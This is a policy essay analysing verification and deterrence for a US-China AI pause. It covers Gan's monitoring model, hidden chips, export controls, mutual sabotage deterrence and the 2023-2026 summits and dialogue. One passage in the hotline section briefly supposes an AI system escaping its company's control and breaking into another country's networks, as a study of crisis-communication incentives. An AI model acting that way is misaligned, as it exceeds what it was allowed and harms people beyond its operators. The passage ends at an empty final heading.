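Plan A is vague about how the two governments would settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises it for having no procedure for joint decisions. A defender of the plan replied that openness and the threat to data centres would be an improvement even if governments had to handle everything else without a clear plan. That may be true, but an inspector who found 5,000 chips missing would need to know whom to tell and what would happen next. The problem could go to the council in the draft agreement, but the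 council has only two members and can act only when both agree.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out when two countries, one six months behind the other in AI, would both sign and keep an agreement to pause. During the pause, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can break the agreement by secretly resuming work on capabilities.

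In Gan's model, a country's payoff is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the value of what it then has, minus what it spends. Survival has a value of 1 and full strategic control a value of 4, which the countries split equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the country that pauses gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

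These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement without monitoring would fail. With monitoring, a country that cheats may be caught in time. Its rival then restarts its own programme, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of only 0.6. The country that cheated also ends up with 1.0.

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if someone cheated, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating gains a country 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 over a race if it succeeds, and cooperation gains it 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 for certain. It will keep its promise if

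2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5

which is the same as

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

Gan calls 0.383 the breakout temptation. If the window is 12 months, the monthly rate of findings, m, has to be at least 0.0319, or about one finding every 31 months.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Each country pays 27 × m, and it won't pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The two conditions can both hold only if

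w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

With a shorter window, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

### Why time runs out

The window at the start of the pause is 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind, because the follower gets 81% of its early progress by copying and learning from the leader's work. As the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy and must make the remaining progress through its own research.

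A lagging country's own research gets faster as its compute grows. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If the lagging country broke out of the pause after two years, it would have 16 times as much compute as when the pause began and do research four times as fast. It would catch up in less than half the time it would have needed at the start, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed.

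| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperation after paying for it | Worth more than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would do better to race than to pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would be possible until month 31.8, after which a breakout would not have time to succeed before the pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, which they never have, so they would not sign.

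Delay would also shorten the agreement. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. The effect would be the same if compute doubled every three months instead of six. The agreement lasts longer if it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Gan illustrates this by lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes keeping the agreement more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

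### Deterred but not stopped

Monitoring that is just good enough to deter a breakout would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. A country that cheated would have a 32% chance of being caught and getting a payoff of 1.0, and a 68% chance of succeeding and getting 3.2. That averages 2.5, the same as the payoff for keeping the promise, so a country that cared only about its average payoff would have no reason to cheat. But one that cheated anyway, because it was reckless or had misjudged the odds, would succeed about two times in three.

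Few governments would be happy to rely on that for their security. To limit a cheat's chance of success to 10%, they would need m = ln(10)/12 = 0.192 even at the start. That is six times what deterrence requires, and each country would lose 5.2 as a result, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

Gan doesn't claim to have measured any of the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, and the dates depend heavily on them. Even a fairly modest increase in the winner's advantage is enough to rule out the agreement. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the temptation would be ln(3/1.5) = 0.693, the countries would need a window of 12.5 months, and they would never sign.

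The result depends just as much on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. Gan also fits the model to a scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let its rival get ahead than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1 and impossible again at month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, avoiding it is worth so little that cooperation barely outlasts the first day. Neither result is a forecast, but they show how unreliable the figure of 18.9 months is.

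Being overtaken during a pause is also not clearly a defeat. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after the scheduled restart. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead. Gan also assumes that the leader's own window for cheating stays fixed at 12 months. If growing compute shrinks that window too, the agreement could end at month 12.4. More evenly matched rivals generally have less time to respond.

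Two countries may fail to reach an agreement even when one is possible. If each expects the other to race, racing is its best choice, so a mutual race remains an equilibrium even with monitoring. Monitoring adds a second equilibrium, in which both keep the agreement, but each country still has to be convinced that the other will keep it.

### Hidden chips

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, far longer than the 18.9-month limit from Gan's model. But the model leaves out Plan A's main goal, controlling where new chips go. The window shrinks in the model because the compute available to a secret programme keeps growing. If every new chip went to an audited site, a secret programme would have only the chips it had hidden at the beginning, and the window would shrink much more slowly.

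It is uncertain how many chips China could secretly divert. The plan's own estimate, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China through 2025. That figure doesn't account for the chance that someone would find the diverted chips later.

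A stock of that size would make the draft agreement's thresholds ineffective. If the owner could connect the chips and use them efficiently, it could do 10^24 FLOP of training in about half an hour. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track down existing chips as soon as possible, before many more are made. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even after many new ones are produced.

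Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because the two governments would keep improving their own AI in the open and would stay far ahead of any secret project. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is one of the plan's weakest because it assumes that compute mainly drives progress and that a secret team wouldn't find a much better algorithm. *Additional research for Plan A* describes substantial uncertainty about secret projects and says that members of the team had different intuitions about them.

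Letting compute grow creates another difficulty. Tom Davidson, whom the same post cites, calls the extra chips "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, the two countries could quickly switch these chips to research and would race faster than if they had never signed. A breakout would not need secrecy, since a government could expel the inspectors and use its audited data centres.

Plan A addresses this with the threat to destroy new data centres. The threat could remove most of the benefit of an open breakout, but it would not help against an undetected one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to strike first, or to destroy them in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because submarines survive an attack, whereas these data centres are meant to be vulnerable. Capping the growth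 of compute would avoid the problem, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that such a cap would be easier to enforce. However, the countries would have to give up the services that the additional chips would have provided.

### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, the threshold for the draft's ban would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years to stop the same models, and the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to one in two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

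This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research despite disliking the idea. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress and rely on more compute instead, because a secret project can copy an idea but not a data centre. Yet it requires companies to publish what they find. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a critic argued that open publication would probably lead someone to an algorithm that could run a superhuman system on modest hardware. A supporter of the plan replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was.

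Secrecy also has a drawback, as another participant pointed out. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out, and the agreement would survive only if both were afraid to use it. No inspection in either design solves this problem, so both designs depend on nobody finding such an algorithm soon.

### The price of letting inspectors in

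In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring covers staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman consider the exposure of such secrets the main obstacle to arms control. The model sets the cost of monitoring at 27, and an agreement is impossible from the start if that cost exceeds 47. A government would therefore refuse to sign if it put the harm from exposing its secrets at about three-quarters of the cost of the inspections.

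Hashes and sealed systems are meant to reduce how much a country reveals when it is inspected. If engineers can build them, they should work reasonably well for checking what a known data centre does. They are less helpful for finding hidden sites, because an inspector who enters a military base to investigate its suspicious electricity use will learn something about the base whether or not it has any AI chips. A government could refuse entry for that reason alone, as Iraq did with its palaces, and its rival would have to judge whether it was hiding chips.

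Plan A makes research public, which leaves inspectors less to steal but also gives a secret project free access to the world's best ideas. The draft agreement keeps dangerous research out of circulation, so inspectors have to interview the researchers. Interviews can't be hashed to conceal their contents, and an inspector with enough expertise to recognise a forbidden discovery could also take it back to their own country.

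## Whether a lead or parity makes agreement easier

The United States is ahead of China in AI and could try to get further ahead before it negotiates. Analysts disagree about whether a larger lead would make agreement easier, because the balance between two rivals affects what each would accept, what each would gain by cheating, and how much time the other would have to respond.

### What a lead is worth

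Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that China would lose. He expected China to accept limits on dangerous AI because it would have no better option. In return, China would get a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Dario Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead while seeking Chinese cooperation.

A lead also lets a country slow down by itself. In Gan's scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader can pause alone for at most 12 months without losing its lead. If it pauses that long and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length cuts the risk to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months cuts it to 7%. All these figures assume that the follower's AI stops being dangerous once the leader has finished its own.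 If it doesn't, the risk is still 94% after the leader's solo pause.

It is less clear that a lead gives a country leverage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly when it proposed the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union responded by building a bomb. For Aschenbrenner's plan to work, China would have to believe that it couldn't catch up and that the United States would keep its promises after winning. If China believed only that it couldn't catch up, it might attack American data centres instead. Officials in the leading country may also lose interest in a deal, as US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did in 1955.

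Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that parity is a better basis for a truce than a lead. They imagine a 10-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is killed. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the starting line, might reasonably run. If both are at the starting line, they should call the race off. Goldstein and Salib add that a lead in AI may become more valuable as it grows, so when the two countries are level, neither gains much by moving slightly ahead.

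That last point holds only if a small lead isn't decisive. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where any lead can win, close races are the most dangerous. Even if both sides want to call off the race, each would gain by secretly starting early.

Suppose winning is worth 1 to each country, losing 0 and a truce 0.6. If the countries are level, a race is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer the truce. But if a secret head start would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, cheating is worth 0.8. Now suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning an open race and the other has 20%. The leader prefers to race. The follower wants the truce and would keep it even if a head start raised its chance to 50%. Parity can therefore make both countries want an agreement while also giving both a reason to break it. (These numbers are invented.)

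Some governments have refused to accept limits that would leave them weaker than their rivals. Soviet negotiators in the 1970s demanded "equality and equal security", and in 1972 the US Congress asked that future treaties not leave American strategic forces smaller than Soviet ones. Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said in 2020 that China would join nuclear talks if the United States came down to its level. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* applies similar reasoning to AI.

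The Cold War seems to support the view that parity makes agreement easier. The Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it had caught up, though Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, and in 1922 Japan agreed to have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Unequal agreements are therefore possible, but a great power will probably want compensation for accepting less and may leave when it feels stronger.

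### Gan's equal and unequal rivals

In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It relies so heavily on copying that its own research is no faster than it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost more than the agreement is worth.

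If the countries are equal in capability too, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheating country would need for it to be decisive. All the agreements in the table require a response window of at least 6.89 months.

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Agreement possible until |
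|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of progress copied | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% copied | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, equal compute, nothing copied | 4.4 | Never possible |
| Equals, six-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Never possible |
| Equals, nine-month lead decisive | 9.0 | Month 5.7 |
| Equals, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
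| Equals, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

Cheaper monitoring would help near equals most. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum window would be 3.45 months, and a follower with equal compute could join an agreement lasting about five months.

China is somewhere between these cases, with about a seventh of American compute. For a follower that copies nothing, Gan's formula for the catch-up time in months is

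T = ln(1 + (1 − e^(−0.0578L)) / κ) / 0.0578

where L is the lag in months and κ is the follower's research speed as a fraction of the leader's. Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of compute, so a seventh of the compute gives a κ of 0.378. With a six-month lag, T is ln(1 + 0.293/0.378)/0.0578, or about 9.9 months. The agreement would then be possible until about month 8. Copying would shorten that, so the 18.9 months in the main example is probably too optimistic for the United States and China, even if Gan's other assumptions are right.

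These results favour a lead, but they assume that the leader's advantage doesn't affect what each country expects to win. In the main example, each expects half of the strategic control that would come from a race, and gets half under the agreement. Suppose the leader expects 55% in both cases. The follower's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.32 if both pause and from 1.0 to 0.88 if both race, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. Its breakout temptation rises from 0.383 to ln(2.32/1.44) = 0.477, and it will pay slightly less for monitoring. The minimum window rises to 8.94 months, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects 60%, the agreement ends at month 2.9, and by the same formulas it can't start at 62%.

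A leader can avoid most of this loss by offering generous terms. If it expected 55% from a race but accepted an equal split under the agreement, the agreement would last until about month 18. If the United States instead used a lead to demand better terms, as it might be tempted to do under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would therefore have more reason to cheat.

Agreement is easiest when the follower would take a long time to catch up but expects to do nearly as well as the leader. That combination is unlikely, because a wide lead usually improves the leader's prospects. Gan points out that these two effects of a lead would work against each other, but the model doesn't connect them. The model also treats the value of a breakout as fixed, although a country far behind might gain little from one.

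### Chip export controls

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to preserve its lead. The reasoning is that frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, few companies can make them, and a state can block shipments more easily than it can keep ideas from spreading. Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to keep China from making its own substitutes for the chips it can't buy.

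Gan's model suggests that chip controls would delay the follower only slightly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving its rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at American companies may therefore be more useful than tighter controls. This result partly reflects the assumption that the follower mostly copies, and chips would matter more against a country that did most of its own research.

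The United States introduced its controls on these chips in 2022, later tightened them, and then partly relaxed them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The next month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now it would consider each application. Sales of a chip to China couldn't exceed half of its sales in the United States, an American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

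The US government approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December and May (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Few arrived at first, and in July a senior US official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, China itself was restricting imports. In August it let in a limited number of H200s but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

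AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them without explaining why. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures the chips in Hong Kong would have increased China's compute by almost a third from its level at the end of 2025.

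Washington then tightened the rules again. Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that will provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies are mostly exempt.

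The effect of the controls is hard to judge, because smuggling has weakened them and American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The controls have probably done more to limit how much AI China can run than how good its best models are.

China is also replacing American chips with its own. James says Chinese chips are cornering the domestic market, but their supply is still limited, since Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Beijing has refused Nvidia's H200s, accepting a shortage now in the hope of independence later. This is some evidence that it doesn't expect a decisive race to end within a few years, since it would then want those chips immediately. It may also have refused them for fear that they contain hidden tracking or shut-off mechanisms.

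### Trading chips for restraint

The H200 decision showed that Washington would relax an export control in exchange for money. It could instead ask China to accept inspections or a limit on training. Chips suit such a bargain because the United States can deliver them in instalments and stop if China cheats. The United States could also send them only to data centres that inspectors monitor, which would make the agreement easier to verify.

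A country can't take back chips it has delivered. If relaxing the controls raised China's compute from a seventh to a quarter of the American total, the response window would shrink from 9.9 months to about 8 under Gan's formula, and the agreement would be possible only until about month 3 instead of month 8. Monitored data centres would reduce this problem but not remove it, since China could expel the inspectors.

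Beijing also may not want what Washington is offering. A government that leaves 600,000 chips in storage won't give up much for more of them. It would probably value chipmaking machines or advanced memory more, but supplying these would do more lasting damage to the American lead, because China could use them to make chips long after a deal had collapsed.

Access to rented computing power would be the easiest concession for the United States to withdraw. An American company could cut off a Chinese customer within hours, and the November rule lets Washington decide each licence separately. This ease of withdrawal makes rental unattractive to Beijing, which is trying to depend less on the United States.

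China would also have to believe that American policy would last. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration that was divided over chip sales and issued the November rule in the week of Trump's planned visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the agency's rule. After two reversals in a year, Beijing has good reason to ask for chips before it restrains itself, while Washington has reason to want the restraint first.

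### Sabotage instead of agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on trust. They argue that a state which bids for dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Its rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none should bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

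Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make a lead less useful, because the country behind could sabotage the leader's project before it was finished. Sabotage could deter a breakout even if it weren't certain to work. With the payoffs in Gan's main example, a 32% chance of being forced back into an ordinary race is enough.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines a similar arrangement, finds that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Seeing enough is difficult because, while a nuclear attack is unmistakable, companies train stronger models all the time and a bid for dominance might look like an ordinary product. A state could wait too long for proof, or act without it and attack a harmless project.

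The threat may also not be believable. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. A government would do it only if it feared the AI project more than retaliation, and its rival would have to know that it did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that such threats risk escalation and require shared beliefs about AI. If Beijing doesn't think superintelligence is close or decisive, it has little reason to threaten war over it, and Washington has little reason to be deterred. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but a company with good backups might recover from one in days.

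History gives only partial support to the idea. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons work in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Sabotage can delay a programme, but it also encourages the state to hide its work better.

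Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that technological progress could make this kind of deterrence temporary. Better algorithms might let a state train a dangerous system in a small hidden data centre, and a state with stronger AI could protect its own networks while breaking into everyone else's. A state with a large enough lead might then sabotage its rivals without fearing sabotage itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think carefully designed deterrence may be a better option than racing.

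Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM would need maintenance, and want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see inside them. States could take some of these steps alone, but few would open their data centres unless their rivals did the same. MAIM would then need an agreement on inspections, which would put commercial and military secrets at the same risk as a treaty would. The inspectors would also learn what to attack.

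## What the United States and China have agreed

Since 2023, the leaders of the United States and China have promised to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The two countries have so far agreed to nothing that would require inspectors. Each government publishes its own account of a summit, and the accounts often differ. A promise that appears in both is fairly solid. If only one government reports a promise, the other may have understood the conversation differently or may not want to commit itself.

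### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed to official talks on AI and its risks in November 2023, when they met near San Francisco. On AI, the two governments announced only these talks, although press reports had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command. The summit also restored high-level military contacts, which China had cut off in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

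American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

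Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024 with the statement on nuclear weapons. Both governments published it in nearly the same words, along with a vaguer sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement changed China's public position, but the United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

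The promise still allows AI to help detect an attack, choose targets or recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision. An officer with only a few minutes to judge a computer's warning might have only nominal control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, a contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun suggests examining each step of deployment and decision-making for risks, then agreeing on red lines. The two countries could also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, or extend it to other strategic weapons.

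Sun also writes that both sides spoke of continuing to cooperate on AI after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. No official talks on AI followed that year.

### What the Beijing summit produced

Accounts conflict over what Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 achieved on AI. On 15 May, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the United States and China had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models (*US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models*, 2026).

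The official texts don't support this. Two days later the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and the renewed listings of more than 400 beef facilities, but doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments.

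The Beijing summit therefore produced an agreement to talk, which only China announced at the time. China's account gained support in July, when the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration. Neither government has described any shared guardrails, which would have been a much bigger step, and MLex's source may have mistaken a discussion topic for a decision.

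### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The planned talks took place in New York on 20 September, in addition to trade negotiations. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they discussed AI but gives no details of that discussion.

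In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and security officials had led the talks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted after the Beijing summit that the trade teams met more often than anyone else and so offered a fairly stable channel. They therefore expected the AI talks to lean towards trade questions, including export controls. A channel that depends on trade talks could also close if a tariff dispute became serious enough.

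Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

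The American name for the dialogue, "super intelligence" or SI, is misleading because Trump prefers it as a term for all AI. It doesn't commit anyone to discuss systems that greatly exceed the best humans. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said more cautiously that China respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). China's own list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and places the dialogue seventh of eight.

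The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts thought the working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

### A hotline with no rules yet

The incident channel was the main new result of the Washington summit, but the governments left most of it undefined. Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

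The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, eight years after they set up their hotline. They signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An equivalent for AI would need a similar definition of which incidents to report, which is difficult because companies routinely see strange behaviour from their models.

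*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

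A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. The US and Chinese defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

A government may also prefer not to call. Suppose an American company loses control of a system that breaks into Chinese networks. To use invented numbers, if Washington says nothing, there is a 20% chance that Beijing takes the break-in for a deliberate attack, which would do the United States 50 units of harm. A warning reduces that chance to 5%, preventing an expected 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 units of harm, so Washington should send it if revealing the failure would do less harm than that. If the company contains the system before it reaches China, Beijing has nothing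 to misread, and the warning is worth nothing to Washington. Without binding rules, governments will therefore tend to use the channel for news that the other side is about to discover anyway. Both countries might learn more from near misses, but governments would have little reason to report them.

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, says even a limited channel could be valuable because governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous. That uncertainty could make a crisis worse.

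### Shenzhen and the missing confirmation

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said neither country should have illusions about their differences. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

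Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

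Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed any of these. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view rather than an agreement between the leaders, and it doesn't mention military decisions. China published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so the omission is some evidence that the Shenzhen understanding was informal, or that Bessent turned a general remark into a more specific one.

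Even if China confirmed the promise, it would permit almost every weapon that either country has, because a person still decides to launch a drone strike when the drones find their own targets. Bessent's first version would go much further, because it could cover each target that a drone chose, but he mostly spoke of "major" operations. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

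The leaders remained far apart on wider rules for AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's foreign ministry had said after the Washington summit that it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a ministry spokesperson responded to a report that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, saying that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (Yicai, *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026).

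### Whether the dialogue met

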